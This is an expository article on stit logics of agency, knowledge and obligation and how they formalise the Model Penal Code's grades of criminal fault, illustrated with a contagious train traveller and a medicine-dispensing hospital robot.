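# Epistemic and deontic logics of acting knowingly, recklessly and negligently

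## Legal grades of fault and the logic of seeing to it that

Epistemic and deontic logics of action are formal languages for describing what agents bring about, what they know while they do it (the epistemic part), and what they are obliged or permitted to do (the deontic part). Philosophers and computer scientists developed them from older work on time, knowledge and duty. One application is criminal law, which grades fault by the wrongdoer's state of mind. Causing a death can be murder, a lesser homicide or no crime, depending on what the person wanted, knew or overlooked. A logic lets one define these grades of fault exactly and work out what follows from the definitions.

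### Guilty act and guilty mind

Lawyers divide a crime into an outward part, the *actus reus* or guilty act, and a mental part, the *mens rea* or guilty mind. A conviction normally needs both, and the prosecutor has to show that they went together, a requirement called concurrence. Jan Broersen (2010), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of Mens Rea*, credits the English jurist Edward Coke with the principle that an act does not make a person guilty unless the mind is guilty too.

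American law takes much of its vocabulary for guilty minds from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a model statute that has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. The Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, adopted the Code in 1962 and republished it with explanatory notes in 1985. Many legislatures enacted parts of it. The Institute's director, Herbert Wechsler, counted thirty-four state codes between 1962 and 1983 that it had influenced, though he added that Georgia and Kansas, for example, had attempted much less than New York or Oregon. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, finds culpability provisions influenced by the Code in twenty-five states.

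Section 2.02 of the Code recognises four grades of fault. Suppose that a contractor blows up a disused warehouse in which a man is sleeping. The contractor kills *purposely* if the man's death is his "conscious object". He kills *knowingly* if he only wants to clear the site but is aware that the blast is "practically certain" to kill the man. He kills *recklessly* if he knows that people often sleep there and goes ahead without looking, because he then "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. He kills *negligently* if it never occurs to him that someone might be sleeping there, though he should have realised this from the bedding at the window. Negligence also requires a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and the failure to perceive it must be a gross departure from the care that a reasonable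 person would take.

Each grade is separated from the next by a different feature. Purpose differs from knowledge in what the contractor is trying to bring about. Knowledge differs from recklessness in degree, since knowledge requires awareness of a near-certainty and recklessness only awareness of a substantial risk. The reckless and the negligent contractor may run the same risk, but only the reckless one has noticed it. Recklessness also requires the risk to be unjustifiable, so a surgeon who is aware of a substantial risk but performs a dangerous operation because the patient will otherwise die is not reckless.

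The Code applies these tests separately to each material element of an offence, whether conduct, circumstance or result. A person acts knowingly toward a circumstance if he is aware that it exists, and awareness of a high probability is enough unless he actually believes the contrary. The grade of the whole offence is the lowest grade that the prosecutor can establish for any element. According to the explanatory notes, if someone kills on purpose in the negligent belief that he must do so to save his own life, the law should treat him like a negligent killer. Proof of a higher grade always satisfies a demand for a lower one, so a person charged with reckless killing cannot defend himself by showing that he killed purposely. This arrangement is convenient for logicians because a grade of fault relates a person to one particular proposition ("the man in the warehouse dies"), as an operator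 such as "knows that" does.

Below negligence comes *strict liability*, which does not depend on the person's state of mind. The Code calls it absolute liability and allows it only for minor offences ("violations") that carry nothing worse than a fine, on the ground that such a fine does not condemn the offender as a criminal conviction does. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* likewise requires one of the four grades for murder, felonies and misdemeanours, but not for violations. Even where liability is strict, the Code requires the harm to be a probable consequence of what the person did.

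Broersen reads the scale as a series of excuses that the law removes one by one. Against a charge that requires purpose, a defendant can plead that he had no bad intentions, or that he did not know what he was doing. If knowledge is enough for guilt, the plea about intentions fails, and if recklessness is enough, so does the plea that he was unsure of the outcome. A defendant charged with negligence cannot plead that he did not realise the risk, and under strict liability no plea about his state of mind helps. He argues that the fewer the excuses, the stronger the obligation, and so each grade should correspond to a different kind of obligation, definable in a logic.

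His paraphrase of the grades is looser than the statute. He describes the knowing actor as "certain" of the result, where the Code's term is "practically certain", and he treats recklessness as knowingly risking an unlawful outcome, without requiring that the risk be substantial and unjustifiable. His logic could not express those requirements, because it has no probabilities and no way of weighing a risk against its benefits. He leaves out purpose because the logic has no operator for goals.

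### Knowledge and obligation as modal operators

Modal logic adds operators such as "necessarily" to propositional logic. The standard account of their meaning uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be, and a relation that picks out the worlds relevant to each world. "Necessarily φ" holds at a world when φ holds at every world the relation reaches from it. Different conditions on the relation give operators with different meanings.

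For knowledge, the relation joins worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. Kφ, "the agent knows that φ", holds at a world when φ holds at every world that the agent cannot tell from it. On the usual idealisation this relation divides the worlds into separate groups, with no telling apart inside a group. Logicians call the resulting logic S5, and its characteristic laws are these:

- Kφ → φ: whatever the agent knows is true.
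- Kφ → KKφ: if the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it.
- ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ: if the agent does not know something, it knows that it does not.

An S5 agent also knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which no person does. The law ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ poorly describes the negligent contractor, who is unaware that there is anything he doesn't know.

Obligation has a weaker logic, because people break rules. Its relation leads from each world to worlds in which everything is as it ought to be. The actual world need not be one of them, so Oφ ("it ought to be that φ") does not imply φ. The only condition on the relation is that every world has at least one ideal alternative. This gives the law Oφ → ¬O¬φ, which means that φ and its negation cannot both be obligatory. The resulting system is KD, also called standard deontic logic.

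The formula Oφ contains no reference to an agent. For example, "It ought to be that the warehouse is empty" doesn't specify who must empty it. Broersen therefore attaches obligations to actions. He defines these obligations with a constant that marks violations, then uses KD as a standard for assessing the resulting operators. To do this, he first needs a way to express in the logic that an agent does something.

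### Moments, histories and choices

Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff expressed agency with the sentence form "a sees to it that φ", or *stit* for short, in which φ may be any sentence, including another stit sentence. They used a sentence form rather than names for events because, as Belnap pointed out in 1991, events, unlike sentences, have no negations. A theory of fault must cover omissions, refraining, and one person's making another act, which requires negating statements of agency and putting one inside another.

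Belnap and Perloff introduced stit in 1988 (Perloff 1991, *Stit and the language of agency*). Brian Chellas's *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency* (1992) compares their theory with an operator for "sees to it that" which he had proposed more than two decades earlier. John Horty's *Agency and obligation* (1996) added an operator for what an agent ought to do, based on a ranking of the available actions, and he expanded the approach into a book in 2001. Andreas Herzig and Nicolas Troquard added knowledge operators to a stit logic in 2006 and, according to Broersen, were the first to do so. Broersen's own work on next-state effects and mens rea followed between 2008 and 2011.

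All of these theories picture time as a tree. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, gives the definitions in a current form. A *moment* is a point in the tree. The ordering of moments may branch toward the future but never toward the past, so every moment has exactly one past. A *history* is one complete path through the tree, a whole course that the world might take. Usually many histories run through a single moment m, and H_m is the set of them. Whether it will rain tomorrow depends on which of these histories is the actual one. For that reason sentences get their truth values at an *index*, a pair m/h made up of a moment and a history through it. (Broersen's term for such a pair is "dynamic state".)

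For each agent and each moment m, the model divides H_m, the set of histories through m, into *choice cells* that do not overlap and together cover all of H_m. Each cell represents one available action and contains the histories that the action leaves open. The agent selects a cell rather than a single history, and whatever else happens in the world determines which history in the cell comes about.

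A small case makes this easier to see. A traveller, a, carries a dangerous contagious disease (the case is Broersen's, and returns below). He boards a train and can sit beside another passenger, b, or at the far end of the carriage. At the same moment b can open the window or leave it shut. Assume for now that anyone who sits next to the traveller catches the disease, window or no window. Ignoring whatever happens later, four histories run through this moment:

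| | b opens the window | b leaves it shut |
|---|---|---|
| a sits beside b | h1: b catches the disease | h2: b catches the disease |
| a sits far away | h3: b stays healthy | h4: b stays healthy |

The rows are the traveller's choice cells, {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}. The columns are the passenger's, {h1, h3} and {h2, h4}.

Two constraints apply to every such model. Under the principle of *no choice between undivided histories*, an agent's present choice cannot separate two histories that will still run together later. Suppose two histories are alike until an hour from now, when the conductor asks for tickets in one but not in the other. Both must lie in the same cell of the traveller's present choice. *Independence of agents* requires that any combination of simultaneous choices by different agents be possible. In the table, this means that no box is empty. Whatever seat the traveller takes,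 his choice cannot stop b from opening the window at that same moment.

Broersen contrasts two of the founders' views on independence. Belnap held that if simultaneous choices were not independent, the theory of agency would have to deal with something as exotic as the entangled particles of quantum mechanics, while Chellas wrote that the correctness of the condition "must be doubted". Everyday examples seem to count against it, such as two people who each decide to take the last free seat. The usual solution is to say that each person chooses only whether to *try* for the seat. Any combination of trying and not trying is then possible, and who ends up sitting is treated as a result. On this reading the constraint is fairly harmless, though it still restricts what a modeller can treat as an action.

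### Plain and deliberative stit

With the model in place the operators have short definitions. At an index m/h:

- □φ holds when φ holds at m/h′ for every history h′ through m. This is *historical necessity*: φ is now inevitable, whatever anyone chooses. Its dual ◇φ says that φ holds on at least one history through m.
- [a]φ holds when φ holds at m/h′ for every history h′ in the choice cell that a has taken, the cell containing h. This is the plain stit operator, which the literature also calls the Chellas stit.

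Let φ be "b will catch the disease". On h1 the traveller's cell is {h1, h2}, and φ holds on both, so [a]φ is true, meaning that the traveller sees to it that b catches the disease. [b]φ is false everywhere, because each of b's cells contains one history with infection and one without. *Cut-free Calculi and Relational Semantics for Temporal STIT Logics* (2019) explains that the operator means the agent's commitment to the choice ensures φ, whichever possibility in the cell turns out to be actual.

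In a variant of the case, an open window protects b, so infection occurs only on h2. If the traveller sits beside b and b leaves the window shut, b falls ill, yet [a]φ is false because the traveller's cell also contains h1, on which b stays healthy. [a]¬φ is false too, so he has guaranteed neither the harm nor its absence. The difference between ¬[a]φ ("a does not see to it that φ") and [a]¬φ ("a sees to it that φ does not happen") will be important for recklessness, because a person who takes a risk is typically in this position.

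The plain operator has the awkward property that □φ implies [a]φ, because a choice cell is always part of H_m and anything that holds on all of H_m therefore holds throughout the cell. If the train will reach the next station on all four histories, the traveller, merely by sitting down, sees to it that the train reaches the next station. The same applies to necessary truths, such as that two and two make four.

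The *deliberative* stit, which Horty and Belnap (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, studied, removes these cases with a second condition:

[a]φ ∧ ¬□φ

The agent's choice guarantees φ, and φ does not happen on every history. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) explains the second condition by the idea that doing something requires the option of not doing it. The formula is slightly weaker than this, since it only requires some history without φ, and that history might need the cooperation of others. By this standard the traveller brings about the infection in the first version of the case, but not the arrival of the train. Despite the name "deliberative", the formula contains nothing about intention or even awareness. The plain operator can be recovered from the deliberative one, since [a]φ is equivalent to "deliberative stit or □φ". *Alternative axiomatics and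 complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) lists equivalences that make the two operators interdefinable.

Under the second condition, "a deliberatively sees to it that φ" does not imply "a deliberatively sees to it that φ-or-ψ", because φ-or-ψ may be inevitable. The traveller, for example, brings it about that b catches the disease, but not that b either catches it or doesn't. Broersen also says that an agent might deliberatively see to φ and to ψ but not to both together, which looks like a slip. If the agent's cell guarantees both φ and ψ, it guarantees their conjunction, and the conjunction is false in any history where φ is false, so both conditions hold for the conjunction.

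### Effects in the next state

In the theories described so far, an action and its effect belong to the same moment. Choosing the seat already makes "b will catch the disease" true at m, on the histories in the chosen cell. In Broersen's logic XSTIT, actions instead take effect in the *next* state. He adds an operator X, where Xφ means "φ holds in the next state along this history", and writes [a xstit]φ for "a sees to it that φ in the next state". This is [a]Xφ in terms of the plain operator. The deliberative version becomes [a xstit]φ ∧ ¬□Xφ.

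He defines the operator for groups as well, with [A xstit]φ meaning that the agents in the set A jointly guarantee φ next. The axioms that give the system its character are the following, where ∅ is the empty group and Ags the group of all agents:

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [∅ xstit]φ ↔ □Xφ | The empty group guarantees only what is inevitable next. |
| [Ags xstit]φ ↔ X□φ | All agents together guarantee exactly what will hold on every history through the next state. |
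| [A xstit]φ → [A ∪ B xstit]φ | A larger group can guarantee at least as much as a smaller one within it. |
| ◇[A xstit]φ ∧ ◇[B xstit]ψ → ◇([A xstit]φ ∧ [B xstit]ψ), for A and B without common members | Choices of separate groups are independent. |

The operator □ obeys S5, and each [A xstit] obeys KD. The plain operator [a] also obeys S5, including the law [a]φ → φ, but [a xstit]φ → φ rightly fails because what an agent brings about for the next state need not be true yet.

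The axiom for Ags implies the principle of no choice between undivided histories, since even all agents together cannot separate histories that still coincide in the next state. Older stit languages had no formula for this principle. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) captures it in a similar way, adding an operator for the group of all agents mainly for this purpose. The axiom also leaves no room for chance, because the combined choices of all agents fix the next state. Anything else that can affect the next state, such as the weather or a faulty brake, must therefore be modelled as another agent.

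Broersen's reasons for the delay changed somewhat between versions of the paper. In the version he submitted to a journal (Broersen 2009), he gives three. First, multi-agent logics with instantaneous effects are undecidable, so no procedure can settle every question of validity in them. Second, computer scientists already model computation as steps from one state to the next. Third, acting involves effort or some process, which takes time. In the 2010 text, his main reason is that the examples he wants to discuss unfold naturally as a sequence of choice points, with the effects of each choice occurring at the next point. He finds it hard to think of a scenario that really needs instantaneous effects, though he allows in a footnote that the mental effects of a choice might be an exception. He assumes nothing about the distance between successive choice points, so they can be arbitrarily close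 together.

The 2010 text also corrects a flaw in Broersen's 2009 definition of X by making X an operator in its own right. The earlier version defined Xφ as [Ags xstit]φ, "all agents together see to it that φ next". Combined with the principle about undivided histories, this makes Xφ → X□φ provable, which means that whatever is going to be true in the next state is inevitable once that state arrives. The tree therefore stops branching after one step.

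Victims often die long after the act, and the logic can represent some of these cases despite its one-step horizon because its operators can be nested. For example, [a xstit]XXφ means that a's present choice already guarantees φ two states after the next one. The logic can therefore represent an infection that is bound to kill after a known number of steps. It cannot express that a choice guarantees death *at some time or other*, and it does not cover plans that need a series of choices, which Broersen assigns to a different, strategic operator.

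### What makes an act voluntary

Before any question of mens rea arises, section 2.01 of the *Model Penal Code* requires the guilty act to be conduct that includes a voluntary act, or the omission of an act that the person was physically able to perform. The Code explains "voluntary" by listing what is excluded, namely reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep, unconsciousness or hypnosis, and any other bodily movement that is not a product of the actor's "effort or determination", whether conscious or habitual. Hawaii's penal code has a positive definition in place of the list, but the commentary published by the Hawaii State Legislature also makes effort and determination the test.

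Broersen tests the stit operators on two cases. In the first, somebody throws a man off a high building, and the man survives by landing on another person, who dies. While falling, the man knows that he is about to hit somebody, but he has committed no guilty act.

In the model, the falling man has a single choice cell at the moment before impact. It contains every history through that moment, and the other person dies on all of them. The plain operator therefore wrongly implies that he sees to it that the person dies. Adding knowledge makes the result worse, because he then counts as *knowingly* seeing to it. The deliberative operator avoids this by adding the condition ¬□Xφ, which fails here because death was inevitable in the next state. It requires that the agent could have acted otherwise, or more exactly that things could have gone otherwise.

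This is close to the Code's requirement but not the same, because the Code's test concerns the origin of a bodily movement and the formula's concerns whether a result was avoidable. The formula classes a sleepwalker's knocking over a lamp as involuntary only if the modeller has given him a single choice cell, which the logic does not require. The modeller therefore has to apply the test of effort and determination earlier, when deciding which movements get their own choice cells. Conversely, a man who fires at a victim whom a falling rock is certain to kill in that same instant moves voluntarily in the Code's sense, but under the formula he does not bring about the death. The Code would treat his case as one of causation under § 2.03, which requires that the result would not have happened but for the conduct. The formula does not match that rule either. If two gunmen fire at once and either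 bullet would have been fatal, neither shot alone passes the "but for" test. Yet each man satisfies [a xstit]φ ∧ ¬□Xφ, since his own choice guaranteed the death and the victim would have lived if both had held their fire.

The moment at which the formula is evaluated also matters. If the man had jumped, he would have had an alternative a few seconds earlier, on the roof. Similarly, under the Code's explanatory notes, a person who becomes unconscious after a voluntary action can still be liable based on the earlier conduct. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel had a choice when he decided to keep driving, so the formula should be evaluated at that index.

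Broersen's second case is the traveller with the disease, who, it now turns out, does not know that he is ill. He chooses to sit next to someone and fatally infects him. He could have sat elsewhere, and so he satisfies the deliberative formula. Broersen answers all the same that there has been no guilty act, even if the law forbids spreading fatal diseases, because in a sense the traveller did not know what he was doing. Voluntariness, he concludes, takes knowledge as well as alternatives, and he offers two definitions built on the idea of *knowingly doing*, K[a xstit]φ:

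- K[a xstit]φ ∧ K¬□Xφ: the agent knows that its action guarantees φ, and knows that φ was not inevitable.
- K[a xstit]φ ∧ ¬K□Xφ: the agent knows that its action guarantees φ, and does not know φ to be inevitable.

The two definitions differ when the agent is unsure whether its action affects the result. A nurse might give a lethal dose to a patient who, for all she can tell, may be dying at that very moment anyway. She fails the condition K¬□Xφ but meets the condition ¬K□Xφ. Even by the standard of the falling man, the definition with ¬K□Xφ is in one way more permissive. Knowledge implies truth, so K¬□Xφ guarantees that the result was avoidable, whereas the nurse would satisfy ¬K□Xφ even if the patient was in fact past saving.

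The Code and Broersen differ on the traveller, however. Section 2.01 ties voluntariness to the bodily movement and does not mention knowledge of results. Walking down a carriage and taking a seat is a product of effort and determination, so the traveller has performed a voluntary act. His ignorance can help him instead under §§ 2.02 and 2.04, where a mistake of fact is a defence if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. If the offence requires recklessness, he is not liable, because he was unaware of any risk. If negligence is enough, his liability depends on whether he should have been aware of the risk, for example because he had been coughing for a week after visiting a sick friend.

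Knowledge should also be kept out of the definition of the act for a reason of principle. If a guilty act required knowing its result, negligence and strict liability, two of the grades Broersen sets out to define, would have nothing to apply to, since in the typical case of either the person did not know. He half concedes the point when he remarks that, by bringing in knowledge, he has already touched on mens rea, and his later definition of strict liability uses [a xstit]φ with no knowledge operator. It is better to treat the traveller's missing knowledge as a fact about his mind, expressed with K, and to define his act by the deliberative formula, which is true of him because he made the infection certain when it had not been certain before.

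## What it is to do something knowingly

K[a]φ, the formula for doing something knowingly, should be false of a traveller who infects his neighbour without knowing that he himself is ill, and true of a traveller who knows he is ill and sits down beside his neighbour anyway. Whether the formula can ever be true depends on what the agent's uncertainty ranges over.

### Uncertainty about one's own action

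Logics that combine knowledge with time usually model an agent's uncertainty as uncertainty about which state they are in, where states correspond to moments of the tree. This works for facts such as whether a door is locked, which are the same on every history through a moment, but not for what the agent does at that moment, which differs between those histories.

In the first version of the train case, anyone who sits beside the traveller catches the disease. Suppose that he knows he is ill, and that he sits beside b on h1 and h2 and far away on h3 and h4. If he could tell moments apart but not histories through the same moment, then on h1 he could not rule out h3 or h4, so he would not know that he was infecting b, even though he knows he is ill and is sitting next to b. Broersen therefore makes uncertainty a relation between indices, which are pairs of a moment and a history. On h1 the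 traveller cannot tell m/h1 from m/h2, because he does not know what b will do about the window, but he can tell both from m/h3 and m/h4. His choice guarantees the infection on both h1 and h2, so he knows that it does.

Duijf, Broersen and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Without Action Types*, express uncertainty between whole moments as a law, which they call settled knowledge:

Kφ → K□φ

Under this law an agent knows only what it knows to be inevitable. If we replace φ with [a]φ, we get K[a]φ → K□[a]φ, and since □[a]φ implies □φ, we also get K[a]φ → K□φ. An agent could then knowingly see to a result only if it knew that the result would happen whatever it chose. No act could satisfy either of Broersen's two definitions of a voluntary act, because both require that the agent does not know the result to be inevitable.

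### Knowingly doing and related formulas

With uncertainty between indices, K[a]φ holds at an index when the agent's choice guarantees φ at every index the agent cannot tell from that one. An agent does φ *unknowingly* when [a]φ is true and K[a]φ is false. For example, the ignorant traveller's choice guarantees an infection, but he does not know this because he cannot tell his situation from one in which he is healthy and sits beside b harmlessly. Broersen remarks that people do far more things unknowingly than knowingly. Someone who sends an email knows that she is sending it, but she also unknowingly brings about countless other effects.

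Changing the order of the operators, or adding ◇, gives formulas with quite different meanings:

- ◇K[a]φ: the agent *can* knowingly see to it that φ. On some history through this moment it does so and knows it.
- K◇[a]φ: the agent knows that one of its choices would guarantee φ. It need not know which.
- [a]XKφ: the agent sees to it that it will know φ in the next state. Broersen reads this as learning, although the formula does not require that the agent was ignorant before.

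An action can be available to someone who is unable to perform it knowingly. Duijf and colleagues illustrate this with a person who has to pick the queen of diamonds from a full deck of cards lying face down. Let φ be "she picks the queen". The queen might lie in any of fifty-two places, so there are fifty-two moments that the person cannot tell apart, and at each she can take any card. One of her choices is certain to produce the queen, so ◇[a]φ is true. She knows this, so K◇[a]φ is also true. But whichever card she takes, she cannot rule out that the queen lies elsewhere. K[a]φ is therefore false even when she takes the right card, and ◇K[a]φ is false too. If she turns the card over as she takes it, she sees to it that she learns whether it is the queen.

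### A robot that dispenses medicine

Suppose that a robot dispenses medicines in a hospital, and that a patient is waiting for treatment. At moment m1 he is not allergic to the standard drug, and at moment m2 he is. The robot has not read his chart and cannot tell m1 from m2. It can give the drug, give an untested substitute, or withhold treatment. By "harm" we mean harm done by a medicine, so a patient who receives nothing counts as unharmed. Eight histories matter:

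| | m1: not allergic | m2: allergic |
|---|---|---|
| gives the drug | d1: unharmed | d2: harmed |
| gives the substitute | s1: unharmed, s1′: harmed | s2: unharmed, s2′: harmed |
| withholds treatment | w1: unharmed | w2: unharmed |

Each box is one choice cell. The cell for the substitute contains two histories, because the present does not settle whether the substitute will harm the patient. The plain stit operator does not require the modeller to specify what determines whether it does. In Broersen's XSTIT, where the choices of all agents together fix the next state, the modeller would have to treat the patient's body as a second agent.

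We assume that the robot always knows which of the three things it is doing. If it has not read the chart, it cannot tell d1 from d2, w1 from w2, or the four substitute histories from one another. Once it has read the chart, it can also tell every index at m1 from every index at m2, so it still cannot tell only s1 from s1′ and s2 from s2′.

Let φ be "the patient will be unharmed". The formulas then have these values:

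| Chart | Choice | [a]φ | K[a]φ | K¬[a]φ | K[a]¬φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unread | drug at m1 | true | false | false | false |
| unread | drug at m2 | false | false | false | false |
| unread | substitute at m1 or m2 | false | false | true | false |
| unread | withhold at m1 or m2 | true | true | false | false |
| read | drug at m1 | true | true | false | false |
| read | drug at m2 | false | false | true | true |
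| read | substitute at m1 or m2 | false | false | true | false |
| read | withhold at m1 or m2 | true | true | false | false |

If the robot hasn't read the chart, giving the drug at m1 differs from giving it at m2 only in the column without a K. The robot guarantees the patient's safety at m1 and harm at m2, but its state of mind is the same in both cases, so the difference is due to luck. If the robot has read the chart, giving the drug at m2 becomes the only choice for which K[a]¬φ is true, meaning that the robot harms the patient knowingly.

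The robot can resolve its doubt about the drug by reading the chart, because that doubt is about which moment it is in. Reading the chart does not resolve its doubt about the substitute, which is about which history within its own choice cell will come about. The robot cannot learn that from any record of the patient's present condition.

When the robot has not read the chart, the position of the negation distinguishes giving the substitute from giving the drug. A robot that gives the substitute knows that it is not guaranteeing safety (K¬[a]φ). A robot that gives the drug does not know that it is guaranteeing safety (¬K[a]φ), but it cannot rule this out either, because the drug may be safe for this patient. In everyday terms, both robots knowingly take a risk. The laws of S5 even imply that the robot giving the drug knows that it does not know the drug to be safe. But a definition of recklessness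 that requires K¬[a]φ applies only to giving the substitute, so the choice of formula will matter for violations of norms.

Withholding looks ideal by these measures only because φ leaves out the patient's need for treatment. Let ψ be "the patient receives a medicine and is unharmed". If the robot has not read the chart, ◇K[a]ψ is false at both moments, so the robot cannot treat the patient in a way it knows to be safe. K◇[a]ψ is false too, since no choice at m2 guarantees ψ. If the robot has read the chart, ◇K[a]ψ is true at m1, while at m2 the robot knows that it has no guaranteed way of treating him safely. If the robot could choose to read the chart at an earlier moment, doing so would be a case of seeing to it that it learns something.

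### Three principles about knowledge and choice

The definitions put no restriction on how an agent's knowledge relates to its choices. Broersen suggests three principles that one may add as axioms. He writes them with his next-state operator [a xstit], which is equivalent to [a]X:

| Principle | Formula |
|---|---|
| Ignorance about concurrent choice | KXφ → K[a xstit]φ |
| Effect recollection | K[a xstit]φ → XKφ |
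| Uniformity of conformant action | ◇K[a xstit]φ → K◇[a xstit]φ |

Under the principle of *ignorance about concurrent choice*, an agent knows about the next state only what it knowingly brings about. This is because agents are assumed not to know what others are choosing at the same moment. Agents choose independently, so another agent's choices cut across each of the first agent's choice cells, and an agent who knew the other's choice could foresee more than its own choice guarantees. The converse, K[a xstit]φ → KXφ, holds in any case, so adding the principle makes "knows that φ comes next" and "knowingly brings φ about" equivalent. Broersen notes that the principle fails for the deliberative operator, since an agent can know that something inevitable, such as the train's arrival, is about to happen.

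There are also counterexamples to the principle for the plain operator. In the version of the train case where an open window protects b, suppose the traveller knows that he is ill and that b hates draughts and will leave the window shut. He sits down beside b, knowing that b will catch the disease, so KXφ is true. But b could open the window, so the traveller's choice does not guarantee the infection, and K[a xstit]φ is false. If the logic includes the principle, it cannot represent this case.

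Without the principle, the logic can describe him, but it does not count him as knowingly infecting b. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the test would be whether he was aware that infection was practically certain, and he was. K[a xstit]φ is therefore a narrower test than the Code's where a harm depends on someone else's predictable behaviour. The formula KXφ comes closer to the Code's awareness of a result, but it does not refer to what the agent does.

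Duijf and colleagues have a related doubt about the version of the principle for the plain operator, Kφ → K[a]φ, which they call the *own-action condition*. Game theorists usually assume that players know one another to be rational. Such a player can rule out that her opponent is making a ridiculous move, even though the move is possible, so she knows more than her own choice guarantees.

*Effect recollection* is the condition that an agent who knowingly brings something about knows in the next state that it has come about. Broersen proposes this only for idealised agents that do not forget. It fails for a man who knowingly drinks until he blacks out, and for a machine that loses its working memory between steps. Forgetting does not lower the grade of fault for what the agent has just done, because concurrence requires the guilty mind to accompany the act, and K[a xstit]φ is evaluated at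 the moment of choice. It does matter for the agent's later choices, for instance if the robot gives a second dose because it has forgotten the first.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings*, adopt a stronger principle, KXφ → XKφ. It covers everything the agent knew would happen, whether or not the agent brought it about.

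*Uniformity* is the condition that if an agent can knowingly see to it that φ, then it knows that at least one of its choices would guarantee φ. Game theorists similarly require a player to have the same moves in all the situations she cannot tell apart. Broersen argues that violating uniformity would be absurd, since the agent would be able to knowingly see to it that φ while considering it possible that none of its choices would guarantee φ.

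The opposite seems less absurd once an agent can be unsure what its options are. Suppose a doctor hurries past a cupboard that may or may not contain an antidote. If the antidote is there, she could reach in and inject it, knowing as she did so that she was saving the patient, so ◇K[a xstit]φ is true. But for all she can tell, the cupboard is empty and she cannot save him, so K◇[a xstit]φ is false. The example no longer violates the principle if the modeller splits the action into two choices, first looking and then injecting. The doctor then cannot knowingly save the patient in a single step, though she does know that she can look. Whether the principle holds therefore depends on how finely the modeller divides actions, as it did with the two people who both want the last free seat.

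Game theorists call situations in which players may not know their own options games of incomplete information, and for Duijf and colleagues these are a reason for not imposing uniformity in general. They also prove that, for the plain operator, the principle is equivalent to one that does not mention action:

◇Kφ → K◇φ

If it is possible for the agent to know φ, then the agent knows that φ is possible. One direction is easy, because we can substitute [a]φ for φ. Ming Xu discussed similar formulas for XSTIT in 2015 and left open whether the other direction holds.

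The robot satisfies uniformity and the own-action condition whether or not it has read the chart. It has the same three options at both moments, and it never distinguishes between two histories in the same choice cell. Effect recollection does not apply until the model includes what the robot knows afterwards.

### Do models need named types of action?

The description of the robot assumed that giving the drug is the same action at m1 and at m2, but the model represents it as two different choice cells, {d1} and {d2}. A stit model has no names for actions, and nothing marks the two cells as the same kind of action. Yet when we ask what the robot knows about giving the drug, we mean one action that it could perform at either moment.

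Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, add such names by labelling each choice cell, which is a particular action or token, with its *type*. They use the types to define an operator for agency in an epistemic sense, [a kstit]φ. It is true when, at every moment the agent cannot tell from the present one, performing the type of action it is now performing would guarantee φ. An agent is able to do φ in the epistemic sense when ◇[a kstit]φ is true.

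Horty and Pacuit were motivated by puzzles about betting on a hidden coin, in which neither ◇K[a]φ nor K◇[a]φ seemed to pick out the cases where the bettor is really able to win. Duijf and colleagues explain that the result for ◇K[a]φ depends on how Horty and Pacuit set up their models. In these models, agents cannot tell apart any two histories through the same moment, so K[a]φ fails even for a bettor who has seen which way up the coin lies and bets correctly.

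Duijf and colleagues transform any model with types into an ordinary epistemic stit model. They leave the tree and the choices alone and change only the relation of uncertainty. In the new model, an agent cannot tell two indices apart if and only if it could not tell them apart before *and* it performs the same type of action at both. Their central theorem covers the case that Horty and Pacuit consider the most natural, in which uncertainty in the original model holds between whole moments. For every φ without a knowledge operator, at every index:

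- [a kstit]φ is true in the original model if and only if K[a]φ is true in the new one.
- Kφ is true in the original model if and only if K□φ is true in the new one.

The first equivalence holds because both formulas require φ at the same indices. [a kstit]φ requires φ on every history where the agent performs the same type of action at a moment it cannot tell from the present one. In the new model, the indices at those histories are exactly the ones that the agent cannot tell from the actual index. All the histories in a choice cell have the same label, so these indices include whole choice cells. φ therefore holds at all of them exactly when [a]φ does, which is the condition for K[a]φ. If uncertainty in the original model does not run between whole moments, the only guarantee is that [a kstit]φ still implies K[a]φ in the new model.

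The robot fits this scheme exactly. If it cannot at first tell any index at m1 or m2 from any other, and we label its choices "drug", "substitute" and "withhold", the transformation produces the uncertainty described for the unread chart, joining d1 to d2, the four substitute histories to one another, and w1 to w2. Epistemic ability in Horty and Pacuit's sense thus becomes ◇K[a]φ, a formula they had rejected.

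In the card example, whether the person can knowingly pick the queen depends on how the actions are labelled. If the types are "take the top card", "take the second card" and so on, the model correctly implies that the person cannot pick the queen in the epistemic sense. But the definition of a label also allows the type "take the queen of diamonds", which would group together the winning choice at each of the fifty-two moments. With that type in the model, the person would count as able to pick the queen knowingly, although the cards lie face down. The modeller has to choose types that the agent can recognise as it acts, and this already requires a judgement about what the agent can tell apart. Duijf and colleagues similarly object that labels only appear informative until someone explains why certain actions should share one.

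With their theorem, the modeller must still judge that {d1} and {d2} are the same to the robot, but now records this judgement in the relation of uncertainty. The advantage is that K[a]φ combines two standard S5 operators, whose logic is well understood. It is not known whether every epistemic stit model can also be turned into a model with types. Duijf and colleagues conjecture that a model can be if it satisfies both the own-action condition and uniformity.

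*Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca 2018) objects to Horty and Pacuit's proposal on technical grounds. Their 2019 paper adds an objection that is more serious for questions of fault, namely that types leave no room for an agent to be uncertain about which action it is performing. They find the same limitation in a logic of responsibility that Emiliano Lorini, Dominique Longin and Eunate Mayor published in 2014, where an agent can never plead that it did not know which action it had chosen.

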